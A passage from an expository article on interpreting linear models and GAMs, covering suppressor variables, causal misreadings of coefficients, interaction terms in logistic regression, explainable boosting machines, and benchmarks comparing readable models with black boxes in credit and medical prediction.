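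Textbooks define a coefficient as the effect of one more unit of a feature with all other features held constant. Salih and Wang point out that this is unrealistic when features change together, as they usually do in practice. Dropping one of two such features makes the formula more stable, but they add that medical researchers often want to keep both because each has its own clinical meaning. Penalties also help, but they have drawbacks. Ridge tends to share the effect evenly between the two features, which makes the coefficients stable. The lasso tends to keep one and drop the other, and Huber and colleagues note that it may drop the cause and keep a feature that merely results from it.

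### Features that only cancel noise

A feature can have a large coefficient even if it is unrelated to the outcome. *On the interpretation of weight vectors of linear models in multivariate neuroimaging* (Haufe, Meinecke and colleagues, 2013) shows this with two sensors that record the brain. One picks up the signal of interest plus noise, such as the heartbeat, and the other picks up only the noise.

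| Signal | Noise | x₁ = signal + noise | x₂ = noise | x₁ − x₂ |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 3 | 4 | 3 | 1 |
| 1 | −2 | −1 | −2 | 1 |
| 0 | 3 | 3 | 3 | 0 |
| 0 | −2 | −2 | −2 | 0 |

The second sensor takes the same values whether or not the signal is present, so it can't predict the signal on its own. The first isn't reliable either, because it can read 3 without the signal and −1 with it. Subtracting the second from the first recovers the signal perfectly, so the best coefficients are 1 and −1. A reader who judges importance by the size of the coefficients would conclude that both sensors detect the signal equally well. Statisticians call a feature like the second sensor (x₂) a suppressor variable.

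A suppressor can even have the larger coefficient. In a second example, two groups of cases differ only in the first feature, and the features have correlated noise. The first feature alone has a correlation of 0.83 with group membership, and the second 0.04. The best linear combination reaches 0.92 by giving the second feature twice the weight of the first. Leaving the suppressor out would make the formula easier to read but less accurate.

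Haufe and colleagues propose a correction that replaces each coefficient with a measure of how far the feature and the model's output rise and fall together. The measure is their covariance, the average product of their deviations from their own averages. In symbols,

a = Σw / Var(ŝ)

where w is the list of coefficients, Σ is the table of the features' variances and covariances, and ŝ is the model's output. If the signal and the noise are independent and each has a variance of 1, then x₁ has a variance of 2, x₂ has a variance of 1, and their covariance is 1. The output is the signal, so Var(ŝ) is also 1, and the corrected weights are

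- a₁ = 2 × 1 + 1 × (−1) = 1
- a₂ = 1 × 1 + 1 × (−1) = 0

The correction rightly gives the suppressor a weight of zero. If the features are uncorrelated, each corrected weight is the coefficient times the feature's variance, divided by the variance of the output. People can then read the signs and zeros of the corrected weights directly from the coefficients.

The original coefficients and the corrected weights suit different purposes. A device that lets a paralysed patient communicate through brain signals needs the original coefficients, because they extract the signal best. A surgeon deciding where to cut needs the corrected weights to see which places carry the signal, because the original coefficients could point to the wrong tissue. Brain researchers still use the correction. For example, *Lifestyle and Transcriptional Signatures Associated with Ethnicity/Race-Related Variations in the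 Functional Connectome* applies it to models that predict behaviour from the connections between brain regions.

However, the corrected weights would explain a loan decision poorly. If a lender's formula uses only the debt ratio, and credit use has a 0.95 correlation with it, the correction would make credit use look 95% as important as the debt ratio when both features are standardised, even though the formula doesn't use it. For ordinary least-squares regression, the correction also gives the same result as checking each feature separately against the outcome, so it discards what the model learned from combining them.

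Suppressors occur outside brain research too. *Explainable AI needs formalization*, by Haufe, Wilming and colleagues (2026), describes a disease that depends on blood pressure but not on age. Suppose normal blood pressure is 100 plus half a person's age, and the disease depends on how far someone is above normal. A 30-year-old with a reading of 130 is 15 above, and a 70-year-old with 140 is 5 above. The best model is blood pressure − 0.5 × age − 100. The disease is equally common at every age in this example, but a doctor might conclude from the negative coefficient that ageing protects people or that the disease is rarer among the old. The model includes age only to adjust the reading for what is normal at that age. The correction gives age a weight of zero, because how far someone is above normal is unrelated to age.

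Auditors can make a similar mistake with sex or race. Suppose a hiring test scores women 5 points lower than equally able men. The best model of job performance corrects for this bias by adding 5 points for women, which gives sex a large coefficient. Removing sex from the model would bring the bias back. In other cases a coefficient for sex does disadvantage one group, and auditors can't tell the two cases apart from its size alone. *Explainable AI needs formalization* therefore warns against treating importance for a protected characteristic as proof that a model exploits it.

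Post-hoc explanation methods have the same problem. In *Scrutinizing XAI using linear ground-truth data with suppressor variables*, Wilming, Budding and colleagues (2023) generated images in which they knew which pixels were related to the outcome, trained linear models on them and applied a range of explanation methods. Most methods, including LIME and SHAP, failed to distinguish the related pixels from suppressors, which influence the model's decision but have no statistical relation to the outcome.

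*Theoretical Behavior of XAI Methods in the Presence of Suppressor Variables*, by Wilming, Kieslich and colleagues (2023), explains why with a two-feature model. The suppressor's coefficient is −c × s₁/s₂ times that of the informative feature, where c is the correlation between the noise in the two features, and s₁ and s₂ are the standard deviations of the noise in the informative feature and the suppressor. If the correlation is 0.8 and s₁ is three times s₂, the suppressor's coefficient is 2.4 times as large as the informative feature's, with the opposite sign. LIME approximately reproduces this ratio. SHAP, in its usual form, multiplies each coefficient by the feature's value, and the smallest counterfactual change also alters the suppressor. The covariance correction gives the suppressor a weight of zero. The analysis covers only linear relationships, and real suppressors usually have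 at least a weak relation to the outcome. Nobody has settled what weight they should get in that case.

*Minimizing False-Positive Attributions in Explanations of Non-Linear Models* (Gjølbye, Haufe and Hansen, 2025) extends the correction to black-box models. Its method, PatternLocal, first fits a linear model around one case, as LIME does, and then measures how the features of similar real cases vary with that model's output. On artificial images with known answers, PatternLocal gave less weight to irrelevant features than the other methods tested. It requires representative training data with enough cases near the one being explained, which a refused applicant or an outside auditor may not have.

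### Reading coefficients as causes

Even when every feature is informative and the correlations are mild, a coefficient may not show what would happen if somebody changed the feature. Medical articles often include a table of coefficients, typically the second table, after one that describes the patients. Westreich and Greenland coined the term "Table 2 fallacy" for the habit of reading every row of that table the same way.

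Their example is a study of whether HIV infection raises the risk of a stroke within ten years. They assume that age affects smoking, that age and smoking both affect the chance of HIV infection, and that all three affect strokes. To isolate the effect of HIV, the researchers include all three in a logistic regression. If the assumptions hold, the coefficients mean different things:

| Feature | What its coefficient measures |
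|---|---|
| HIV | The whole effect of infection on the log-odds of a stroke |
| Smoking | The effect of smoking, except the part that comes from a higher risk of HIV |
| Age | The effect of age, except the parts that come through smoking and HIV |

A variable's whole effect can be much larger than its coefficient. Suppose a lender adds a recent job loss to its formula with a coefficient of 0.2, next to 0.8 for each missed payment. If losing a job leads to 1.5 extra missed payments on average, its average whole effect on the log-odds of default is 0.2 + 1.5 × 0.8 = 1.4. A government that relied on the 0.2 when deciding how to prevent defaults would seriously underestimate the effect of job loss.

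An unrecorded influence can make more of the coefficients wrong. Suppose stress leads people to smoke and also causes strokes directly. The HIV coefficient is still correct, because in this example stress affects HIV only through smoking, which the model includes. The smoking coefficient is now wrong because it includes some of the harm from stress. The age coefficient is also wrong, even though stress is unrelated to age. If age and stress both make people smoke more, then among people who smoke equally, the older ones tend to be less stressed. The age coefficient compares people who smoke equally, so it includes some of the benefit of lower stress.

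Westreich and Greenland recommend printing only the coefficient the study set out to estimate, or fitting a separate model for each effect. In their original example, which does not include stress, the model for smoking would leave out HIV, and the model for age would leave out both HIV and smoking. *Revisiting the Table 2 fallacy*, which examines preeclampsia and premature birth in almost three million Californian births, reports that printing different kinds of effect together is still common.

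The coefficients in credit and welfare models are harder to take at face value than the one in the HIV study. Epidemiologists at least choose the other features so that one coefficient has a causal meaning. A lender usually chooses all its features because they improve prediction, so it has no reason to expect any coefficient to measure a feature's whole effect. In the pneumonia project, for example, the asthma coefficient partly measured the effect of intensive care.

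### Explaining the model and explaining the world

Defenders of readable models can accept all of these examples and still hold that the coefficients are exact. In the blood pressure model, adding ten years to someone's age while leaving the reading unchanged lowers the score by exactly 5. The error arises only when a doctor draws a conclusion about ageing and disease. *DNAMite* (2024) calls a model "glass-box" if a collection of simple plots can describe it completely, and a linear model needs only one straight line per feature. The paper contrasts such models with SHAP and LIME, which it calls inexact. An organisation that explains a black box after training may end up with an inaccurate description of a model that is itself inaccurate about the world.

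*A Theoretical Framework for AI Models Explainability with Application in Biomedicine* (Rizzo, Veneri and colleagues, 2022) separates the evidence taken from a model, such as its coefficients, from the meaning people give to it. With a linear model, the evidence is easy to obtain and completely accurate, but people can still misinterpret it, and a wrong interpretation can sound convincing.

Some critics overlook this distinction. The lender's table of contributions explains an individual decision, but Salih and Wang believe that a linear model cannot do this, which is partly why they conclude that simple models deserve the same treatment as complex ones under explainability requirements. *Explainable AI needs formalization* has a better case when it argues that nobody can interpret even a simple model unambiguously without knowing how the data arose. A doctor who wants to learn about a disease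 needs that knowledge, but a refused applicant who wants to know how the lender reached its decision does not.

Which kind of explanation people need depends on what they want to find out.

| Question | About the model or the world? | What can answer it |
|---|---|---|
| Why did the lender refuse me? | Model | The contributions of my features, compared with a stated reference |
| What would get my loan approved? | Model | The coefficients and the lender's limit |
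| What would make me better able to repay? | World | Evidence about causes, for example from a trial of debt advice |
| Which features does the lender have to keep collecting? | Model | The nonzero coefficients |
| Which measurements are related to a disease? | World | Each measurement's relation to the disease, with suppressors excluded |
| Does the system disadvantage women? | Both | The coefficients, the decisions for men and women, and their actual outcomes |
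| Can this patient safely stay at home? | World | Evidence about patients treated at home |

It is easy to confuse advice on meeting the lender's rule with advice on becoming more likely to repay. The refused applicant could reach the required debt ratio of 16.5 by moving debt to a relative who doesn't report it, but would be no more likely to repay. Even advice on meeting the rule requires some knowledge of the world when changing one feature also changes another. For example, an applicant who closes a credit card to reduce borrowing may also lose available credit, which raises the share of credit in use.

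## Interactions, curves and large numbers of features

In the loan formula, a missed payment counts the same whatever the applicant's debts. A lender that considers it a worse sign in someone with heavy debts can add an interaction term, which multiplies two features together:

log-odds of default = −2.0 + 0.8 × missed payments + 0.03 × debt ratio − 0.10 × years with the bank + 0.01 × missed payments × debt ratio

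Each missed payment now adds 0.8 plus 0.01 times the debt ratio to the log-odds, which is 1.0 at a ratio of 20 and 1.4 at a ratio of 60. Each percentage point of the debt ratio adds 0.03 for someone who has never missed a payment and 0.05 for someone who has missed two. For the refused applicant, the new term is 0.01 × 2 × 40 = 0.8, which raises the log-odds from 0.3 to 1.1 and the probability of default from 57% to 75%.

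Anyone can still work out this formula by hand, but one number per feature no longer describes it. The applicant's extra 0.8 comes from missed payments and debt together, and the formula doesn't divide it between them. The coefficient of 0.8 for missed payments now applies only to someone with no debt. Advice also becomes conditional. After five years with the bank, the highest debt ratio the lender approves is about 70 for someone with no missed payments, 32 with one and 10 with two.

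### Interactions in log-odds and in probability

The 0.01 describes how the two features combine on the log-odds scale. On the probability scale, features interact even without an interaction term. Under the original loan formula, a first missed payment raises the probability of default for someone who has been a customer for five years by about 12 percentage points at a debt ratio of 20, and by 19 at a ratio of 60. This happens because the same change in log-odds changes the probability most when the probability is near 50%.

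This can even reverse the direction of an interaction. With the new term in the formula, the same customer's probability of default changes as follows:

| Missed payments | Debt ratio 20 | Debt ratio 60 | Extra increase at the higher ratio |
|---|---|---|---|
| From 0 to 1 | 13.0% to 28.9% | 33.2% to 66.8% | +17.7 points |
| From 2 to 3 | 52.5% to 75.0% | 89.1% to 97.1% | −14.5 points |

The interaction coefficient is positive in both rows. But a heavily indebted customer with two missed payments already has an 89% probability of default, so a third can't raise it much.

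Ai and Norton (2003), in *Interaction terms in logit and probit models*, warned economists about this. For two features that vary continuously, the interaction in probability is the rate at which the effect of one changes as the other increases:

k₁₂ × p(1−p) + (k₁ + k₁₂x₂)(k₂ + k₁₂x₁) × p(1−p)(1−2p)

Here k₁₂ is the interaction coefficient, k₁ and k₂ are the features' own coefficients, and p is the person's probability. The part after the plus sign remains even if k₁₂ is zero, and it changes sign when p passes 50%. The interaction therefore differs in size, and sometimes in direction, from one person to the next. Norton, Wang and Ai report in *Computing interaction effects and standard errors in logit and probit models* that a review of 13 economics journals found 72 articles from 1980 to 2000 with interaction terms in models of this kind, and that none of them interpreted the coefficient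 correctly.

The usual reading also fails for odds. In the loan formula, a missed payment multiplies the odds of default by 2.7 at a ratio of 20 and by 4.1 at a ratio of 60. The interaction coefficient gives only the ratio of these two odds ratios, about 1.5.

Simonsohn (2017), in *Interactions in Logit Regressions*, separates "conceptual" interactions, where one feature changes the meaning of another, from "mechanical" ones, which arise only because probabilities cannot go below 0 or above 1. The interaction coefficient captures only the conceptual kind. That is enough to explain a refusal to an applicant, because the lender's cutoff is a fixed number on the log-odds scale. A lender that sets interest rates by expected losses needs the probabilities and has to calculate them for each customer. An average effect would be of little use to it. In one of Simonsohn's examples, effects of +0.11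 and −0.08 average to +0.015, which describes neither case.

### How quickly the terms multiply

A model with n features has n(n−1)/2 possible pairs, and groups of three multiply faster still.

| Features | Pairs | Groups of three |
|---|---|---|
| 3 | 3 | 1 |
| 12 | 66 | 220 |
| 46 | 1,035 | 15,180 |
| 250 | 31,125 | 2,573,000 |

Someone who can follow 12 coefficients might, with patience, follow another 66 for pairwise interactions, but nobody can follow 31,125. The data can't support that many either. If none of those pairs really interacted and an analyst tested each at the 5% significance level, about 1,560 would still look significant. Readable models therefore include only a few pairs. In the pneumonia project, which had 46 features, Caruana and colleagues used 10 of the 1,035 possible pairs.

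A model with fewer terms is quicker to check and run, and is sometimes almost as accurate. Greenwell, Dahlmann and Dhoble (2023), in *Explainable Boosting Machines with Sparsity*, predicted how fast the nerve disease ALS would progress in 1,822 patients. Their GAM had 379 terms, made up of one curve for each of the 369 features and ten pairwise interactions. They then ran the lasso with each term's output as a feature, which left 19 terms and barely changed the prediction error. The comparison slightly favors the shorter model, because they chose the strength of the penalty using the same test patients.

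Nineteen terms are few enough to read, but many have names such as "meansquares.slope.weight". Unlike a patient's weight, the mean square of its slope has no everyday meaning, so doctors would find it hard to check a curve for it against medical experience. A short list of such features can be harder to understand than a longer list of plain measurements.

Encoding causes a similar problem with categories. A linear model can't multiply "rents" by a number, so the analyst turns each category into a yes-or-no feature and usually leaves one out as the reference. Suppose the log-odds of default, other things being equal, are −2 for owners, −1.5 for people who live with their parents and −1 for renters. The coefficient for living with parents is then +0.5 if owners are the reference, −0.5 if renters are, and 0 if the analyst measures from the average of the three groups. All three versions give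 every applicant the same score, but an applicant who lives with their parents could read the coefficient as a penalty, a bonus or no effect, depending on the version.

Some datasets have no meaningful feature names. In *Pushing the Boundaries of Interpretability*, Liyanage and Thayasivam (2025) trained a GAM with pairwise terms on a well-known set of card transactions whose owners had anonymised the features. The model's curves are exact, but an outsider cannot tell what the features represent.

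### From bands to curves

Even without interactions, one coefficient may be too few for a feature, because risk need not rise in a straight line. Credit scorecards solve this with their bands. The usual value for a band is its weight of evidence, the logarithm of the share of defaulters in the band divided by the share of repayers in it. With invented figures for the debt ratio:

| Debt ratio | Share of defaulters | Share of repayers | Weight of evidence |
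|---|---|---|---|
| Under 20 | 20% | 40% | −0.69 |
| 20 to 40 | 30% | 40% | −0.29 |
| Over 40 | 50% | 20% | +0.92 |

The step into the top band is three times as large as the step before it, which a straight line could not express.

The drawback is that the score jumps at each boundary. An applicant who cuts their debt ratio from 60 to 41 gains nothing, while one who goes from 41 to 39 gains the whole step. The values for each feature are also calculated separately from the other features. If people with heavy debts have also missed more payments, part of the 0.92 reflects those missed payments. The model multiplies all three values by the same coefficient, which can shrink them together but can't change their relative sizes.

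An analyst can instead give every band its own coefficient and fit them all together. But nothing in such a model keeps the coefficients of neighbouring bands similar, so with many narrow bands they can jump around at random. Chang, Tan and colleagues (2020) tried both kinds of banding with up to 255 bands per feature in *How Interpretable and Trustworthy are GAMs?*, and neither was more accurate on average than plain logistic regression.

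GAMs, which date from the 1980s, use curves instead of bands and fit all the curves at the same time. Logistic regression is the special case in which every curve is a straight line. Older GAMs usually build their curves from splines, which are smooth pieces joined end to end. Each feature has a graph instead of a single coefficient, with the feature's value on the horizontal axis and its contribution to the log-odds on the vertical axis.

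### How an explainable boosting machine works

The explainable boosting machine, which Amsterdam used for its welfare model, builds the curves from small decision trees. Nori, Jenkins and colleagues (2019), in *InterpretML*, introduced it as part of a free software package. For the loan example, training would go like this:

1. Start by giving every applicant the same prediction, and record the errors.
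2. Fit a small tree to the errors using missed payments alone, and add a small fraction of its output to the predictions.
3. Do the same with the debt ratio alone, then with years with the bank alone.
4. Go round the features again, thousands of times if necessary, until predictions for held-back applicants stop improving.
5. Add up all the trees for each feature.

Ordinary boosted trees combine features within a tree, but here each tree uses only one, so the hundreds of trees for missed payments add up to a single curve. Each tree changes the model only slightly, so the order of the features hardly matters, and cycling through the features lets the model divide a shared effect among correlated ones. The software repeats the procedure on different samples of the data and averages the curves. The spread between samples gives a rough idea of how reliable each part of a curve is.

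Pairs come afterwards. Caruana (2020) describes freezing the curves and looking for pairs in the errors that remain. Fitting a full model to every pair would take too long, so Lou, Caruana and colleagues (2013), in *Accurate Intelligible Models with Pairwise Interactions*, devised a quick test called FAST. It cuts each of the two features once, which sorts the applicants into four groups, and predicts the average remaining error in each group. It tries every position for the cuts and records how much the best one reduces the squared error. Suppose it finds this pattern in four groups of equal size:

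| Defaults compared with the prediction | Few missed payments | Many missed payments |
|---|---|---|
| Low debt | 10 points too many | 10 points too few |
| High debt | 10 points too few | 10 points too many |

Raising the curve for high debt would help one group and hurt the other by the same amount, so only a joint term can remove these errors. The software ranks all the pairs, then trains small two-feature trees on the highest-ranked ones. The result for each pair is a heat map, a grid in which colour shows how much each combination adds or subtracts.

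The finished model is a set of lookup tables. To score an applicant, the software looks up their value in each table and adds up the entries, as a loan officer does with a scorecard. In the pneumonia model, the age curve contributes about −0.25 to the log-odds for patients under 50 and 0.35 for those 85 and over. The difference of 0.6 multiplies the odds of death by about 1.8. But age also appears in heat maps with breathing rate and with cancer, so a doctor who wants the whole effect of age for one patient has to add those entries too.

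These tables can get very large. According to InterpretML's *ExplainableBoostingRegressor* documentation, the software adds nine pairwise interactions for every ten features by default, so a model with 250 features would have 250 curves and 225 heat maps. Each heat map can have up to 4,096 cells (64 × 64).

The search can also choose the wrong pairs. If credit use closely follows the debt ratio, a real interaction between debt and missed payments may look like one between credit use and missed payments. Lou and colleagues expect the false pair to weaken once the model includes the true one, but this is less likely when a method picks all its pairs at once. Charran and Das Mahapatra (2023), in *Cross Feature Selection to Eliminate Spurious Interactions and Single Feature Dominance*, add that one feature can dominate the selected pairs. This happened in the ALS model, where all ten surviving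 pairs include "Onset.Delta", apparently the time since the disease began. The lasso removed that feature's own curve, so finding its effect means combining ten heat maps.

### Dividing a prediction between features and pairs

Even when a model includes the right pairs of features, its predictions don't determine its curves and heat maps. *Purifying Interaction Effects with the Functional ANOVA* (Lengerich, Tan and colleagues, 2019) shows this with two yes-or-no features. For example, a lender might add 1 to the log-odds of applicants who have both high debt and a missed payment, and add nothing for anyone else. At least three additive models produce exactly these scores. Each cell below adds, in order, the baseline, the effect of debt, the effect of the missed payment and the effect of the combination.

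| Applicant has | Version A | Version B | Version C | Total |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Neither | 0 + 0 + 0 + 0 | 0 + 0 + 0 + 0 | 0.25 − 0.25 − 0.25 + 0.25 | 0 |
| High debt only | 0 + 0 + 0 + 0 | 0 + 1 + 0 − 1 | 0.25 + 0.25 − 0.25 − 0.25 | 0 |
| Missed payment only | 0 + 0 + 0 + 0 | 0 + 0 + 1 − 1 | 0.25 − 0.25 + 0.25 − 0.25 | 0 |
| Both | 0 + 0 + 0 + 1 | 0 + 1 + 1 − 1 | 0.25 + 0.25 + 0.25 + 0.25 | 1 |

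In version A, debt has no effect of its own and the combination makes things worse. In version B, debt alone adds 1 and the interaction term lowers the score. Two auditors who each saw a different version could draw opposite conclusions, even though both versions give every applicant the same result.

Lengerich and colleagues propose always using version C, which they call pure. It assigns as much as possible to the single features, so the interaction contains only what they cannot express. Their algorithm moves the average of each row and column of an interaction table into the matching single-feature curve, which doesn't change any prediction. It repeats this until every row and column averages zero.

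The averages depend on who the customers are. Version C assumes that half of them have high debt, half have a missed payment, and the two are unrelated, so high debt on its own raises the score by 0.5. If only one customer in ten had a missed payment, the same procedure would give high debt an effect of 0.1. The coefficient for missed payments in the loan formula also depends on the customers. It is 0.8 when the debt ratio is measured from zero, 1.05 when it is measured from the customers' average of 25, and would be 1.25 if that average were 45. A lender that publishes such a model has to state which population it averaged over, because otherwise the effects of single features have no definite meaning.

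The problem also occurs with real data. Lengerich and colleagues trained boosted trees with two-feature interactions on Californian house prices. Before purification, the model's map of latitude and longitude placed the most expensive property in the Pacific Ocean. Explainable boosting machines are less affected because they fit single features first. Even so, in a model of deaths in intensive care, purification visibly changed the curve for a kidney test that appeared in many interactions.

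### Equally accurate models with different curves

Lengerich and colleagues' examples describe one set of predictions in several ways, whereas Chang and colleagues compared GAMs that make different predictions but are about equally accurate. They trained several kinds of GAM on ten datasets, including one on reoffending among people whom COMPAS had scored. On that dataset, four of the GAMs had AUCs between 0.742 and 0.745, a difference well within the variation between repeated runs. One showed a strong effect of race and another almost none. Predicted risk also rose steeply with the length of a person's stay in jail in one model but did not change with it in another.

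The training methods explain much of this. The GAM that showed no race effect was a greedy version of the explainable boosting machine. At each step, the greedy version updates the feature that reduces the error most, so other features related to race can absorb its effect before race is updated. The standard version updates each feature in turn and showed a larger effect of race. An auditor could mistake the greedy model's flat line for proof that race makes no difference in the data.

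Greedy training can also harm small groups, because a feature that matters to few people adds little to average accuracy. On census data about incomes, the greedy version's prediction error was 5% higher than the standard version's overall, and 19% higher for the 271 people whose race the census recorded as "other". On the reoffending data, the error was 6% higher for Asian defendants, though there were only 31 of them, and slightly lower for Native Americans. Chang and colleagues therefore advise against very sparse GAMs for detecting bias, whereas Rudin prefers short models because people can follow them. Both have a point, since a long model can include more patterns, but people may not have time to find them.

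The shape of a curve also depends on the method. In data on intensive-care patients, staff had often not measured how well healthier patients absorbed oxygen, and someone had filled the gaps with the average value of 332. Tree-based curves showed a sudden drop in risk at exactly 332, which revealed the error. A spline could not bend that sharply, so it spread the drop over values from 300 to 600 and underestimated the danger to real patients in that range. But trees also produce false jumps. When Chang and colleagues generated outcomes from a smooth curve for blood pressure, the tree-based models still showed sudden drops at some of the same places as they had with the real outcomes.

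Software settings can have similar effects. InterpretML's developers turned on smoothing and some greedy steps by default in February 2024, and they warn in the documentation that this may change the graphs. A bank that retrained its model on the same records after the update might have had to give some customers different reasons.

### Coefficients with a neural network added

Another approach keeps the coefficients and adds a neural network to capture what they miss. In *FINDR*, an August 2026 study of credit models, Medina-Olivares, Lessmann and Crook write the log-odds as a weighted sum of the features plus the output of a network. Both parts could express a straight-line effect of debt, so training might put it in either, much as in the debt and missed-payment tables. The method prevents this by removing from the network's internal signals everything that a weighted sum of the features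 could reproduce, so straight-line effects always go to the coefficients.

That makes the coefficients unique, but they may still explain only a small part of the decision. The study therefore measures how much they explain in three ways:

- The explained variability ratio is the share of the variation in the log-odds that comes from the weighted sum.
- The decision disagreement rate is the share of people who would get a different yes-or-no prediction from the weighted sum alone.
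- The counterfactual sign error rate tests a coefficient's direction. It changes a feature in the direction that should raise the risk according to the coefficient, and counts how often the full model's risk falls instead.

In a simulation where the true relationship was linear, the weighted sum accounted for nearly all the variation. When the simulated data included curves and interactions, its share fell to 56%. Two of the eight real credit datasets, Taiwan (30,000 clients, 22 features) and MyHome (7,000 loans, 7 features), show a similar contrast.

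| Measure | Taiwan | MyHome |
|---|---|---|
| Variation explained by the coefficients | 52.7% | 93.5% |
| Decisions that differ without the network | 8.4% | 2.2% |
| Sign errors, best feature | 8.8% | 0.0% |
| Sign errors, worst feature | 47.0% | 0.4% |

For MyHome, a lender could explain nearly all its decisions with the coefficients, and the network is barely more accurate than plain logistic regression. In Taiwan, the network clearly improves accuracy, but the coefficients describe its behavior poorly. About one client in twelve would get a different decision without the network. For the worst feature, advice based on the sign of its coefficient would be wrong for almost half of the clients.

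A lender can use these measures to detect when its coefficients stop being an adequate explanation, which it can't do with a plain logistic regression or a plain neural network. But the lender must repeat them whenever it changes the model. In the simulation with interactions, for example, adding a strong penalty for differences in scores between two groups raised the worst sign error rate from 4% to 42%.

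The disagreement rate can also mislead, because it is based on a lender that refuses anyone whose probability of default is above 50%. In a British dataset where 4% of borrowers defaulted, the rate was zero, although the coefficients explained only 75% of the variation and the worst feature had the wrong sign for 43% of applicants. With so few defaults, hardly anyone is likely to reach 50% with or without the network, so the two versions agree almost automatically. A lender with a lower limit, such as the 40% in the loan example, would have to recalculate the rate at that limit.

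## How much accuracy a readable model gives up

Rudin's proposals depend on her claim that readable models are usually almost as accurate as black boxes on tabular data with meaningful features. The dispute is over whether a readable model predicts new cases in such data as well as the best model of any kind, and the answer differs for plain linear models, short scores and GAMs.

### The FICO challenge and the clinical review

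In 2018 the credit-scoring company FICO, together with Google and several universities, ran a competition called the Explainable Machine Learning Challenge. Teams received anonymised applications for home equity credit, which is borrowing secured on a house. They had to predict who would fall seriously behind on payments, and explain the predictions. Rudin's team found that the best black boxes and the readable models differed in accuracy by less than one percentage point, which was within the margin of error. It therefore entered a readable model, which combined the features into several small scores and then added those up. Rudin and Joanna Radin described the contest in 2019 in *Why Are We Using Black Box Models in AI When We Don't Need To?*

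This was a single dataset of about 10,000 applications, and it suited simple models. One of its 23 features was a risk score that already summarised much of the borrower's history.

In *A systematic review shows no performance benefit of machine learning over logistic regression for clinical prediction models*, Christodoulou and colleagues (2019) collected 282 comparisons from 71 studies and sorted them by risk of bias. A comparison could be biased if, for example, the researchers gave the two methods different features or tested them improperly.

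| Risk of bias | Comparisons | Average advantage of machine learning, in log-odds of the AUC |
|---|---|---|
| Low | 145 | 0.00 (95% interval −0.18 to 0.18) |
| High | 137 | 0.34 (95% interval 0.20 to 0.47) |

If logistic regression has an AUC of 0.75, an advantage of 0.34 means an AUC of 0.81 for machine learning. That advantage disappeared in the fairer comparisons. But the interval for those comparisons runs from about 0.71 to 0.78, again taking 0.75 for logistic regression, so an average gap of 0.02 or 0.03 in either direction remains possible. Many of the machine-learning models were also single decision trees or older neural networks, which are weaker than today's methods.

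### Where straight lines fall behind

The January 2026 benchmark *Interpretable ML Under the Microscope* compared readable methods with one another on 216 real datasets. On the 137 where the outcome was a quantity, explainable boosting machines (EBMs), the GAMs built from small trees, ranked first. They were followed by symbolic regression (which searches for a short formula), a GAM built from neural networks, and a lasso that could also use powers and products of features. Plain linear models ranked near the bottom.

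Linear models held up well in some conditions. When one feature closely tracked the outcome, all the methods did about equally well. The lasso also did better relative to other methods when a dataset had many features and few cases, a situation in which EBMs lost accuracy. When the models were trained without a quarter of the range of outcomes and then tested on that quarter, the lasso did relatively well, while decision trees and the lasso with powers and products fell in the rankings.

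The other 79 datasets had yes-or-no outcomes, as most decisions about people do. EBMs had a slight lead on these, but the other methods, including logistic regression, overlapped so much that no stable ranking emerged. Logistic regression did relatively better when a single feature almost separated the two groups, which may help explain the FICO result. The best method varied from one dataset to the next, and the researchers could not predict it from measures such as size or class balance, so a lender would have to try several on its own data.

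In the benchmark's regression datasets, the lasso used fewer coefficients than ordinary linear regression without a measurable loss of accuracy. A method that searches for the smallest good decision tree produced much smaller trees than the usual method and was only slightly less accurate. Cutting terms therefore seems to reduce accuracy less than requiring linear relationships does, at least down to the model sizes these methods produced. The benchmark did not include scores with whole-number points, such as those from RiskSLIM, or any black-box model.

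### Curves recover most of the loss

*TabArena* (2025), a benchmark by Nick Erickson and colleagues, tested readable models and black boxes in the same way. The team examined 1,053 datasets and kept 51, removing duplicates, artificial data and other unsuitable ones. The table gives the models' AUC on some of the 51 after tuning. LightGBM is a widely used program for gradient-boosted trees.

| Dataset | Rows | Linear model | EBM | LightGBM | Best black box |
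|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Credit-card default | 30,000 | 0.745 | 0.783 | 0.785 | 0.788 |
| German credit | 1,000 | 0.780 | 0.782 | 0.792 | 0.796 |
| Bank marketing | 45,211 | 0.748 | 0.763 | 0.765 | 0.766 |
| Blood donation | 748 | 0.747 | 0.743 | 0.743 | 0.756 |
| Customers leaving a company | 5,000 | 0.816 | 0.924 | 0.920 | 0.932 |
| Airline passenger satisfaction | 129,880 | 0.964 | 0.986 | 0.995 | 0.996 |

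On the credit-card data, the linear model is four points behind LightGBM, and the EBM closes nearly all of that gap. This data covers the Taiwanese clients for whom the coefficients in the August 2026 credit study described only about half of the variation in the scores. On the German data, the differences are within TabArena's margin of about 0.02, so 1,000 customers are too few to show which model is best. On the blood-donor data, the linear model slightly beats the boosted trees. The last column slightly overstates the accuracy of the black boxes, because the best one was chosen after the test.

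The EBM falls clearly behind on the airline data, which has enough passengers for a model to learn combinations of three or more features. In earlier studies, a GAM did slightly better than boosted trees on the pneumonia patients, but on Selbæk and Hammer's datasets the black boxes averaged 0.917 against 0.900 for a GAM.

Linear models can lose far more accuracy when they predict quantities. For the strength of concrete, the typical error was 8.2 for the linear model, 4.4 for the EBM and 4.1 for the best black box. For the noise from an aircraft wing, the errors were 4.8, 2.0 and 1.1, so even the EBM's error was almost twice the black box's.

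A GAM can also reach high accuracy by becoming hard to read. *Rethinking GA2Ms* (Dimitriadis, Machlanski and colleagues, 2026) tested a GAM with pairwise terms on 300 datasets. The model ranked 7th of 32 methods in classification and 11th of 29 in regression, level with well-known black boxes. But it includes a term for every pair of features, so a table with 30 features needs 435 surfaces on top of its 30 curves. *BAM* (Koike, 2026) argues that even the selected pairs in models such as EBMs have surfaces too irregular for anyone to check against expert knowledge. Koike instead limits each pair to a single smooth bump. On six datasets, the resulting model was about as accurate as GAMs without pairs and came close to GAMs with unrestricted pairs.

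Smooth curves may have an advantage when new cases differ from old ones. Dimitriadis and colleagues searched 22 regression datasets for connected regions that simple models predicted poorly. They removed those regions, trained their GAM and LightGBM on the remaining cases, and tested both on the missing regions. The GAM lost less accuracy than LightGBM on 18 of the 22 datasets. Its drop in R², the share of variation a model explains, was smaller by 0.25 on average, but two datasets account for more than half of that average, and the median difference was 0.12. The datasets had only numerical features, so the result may not apply to yes-or-no decisions based on credit files.

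### Tabular foundation models

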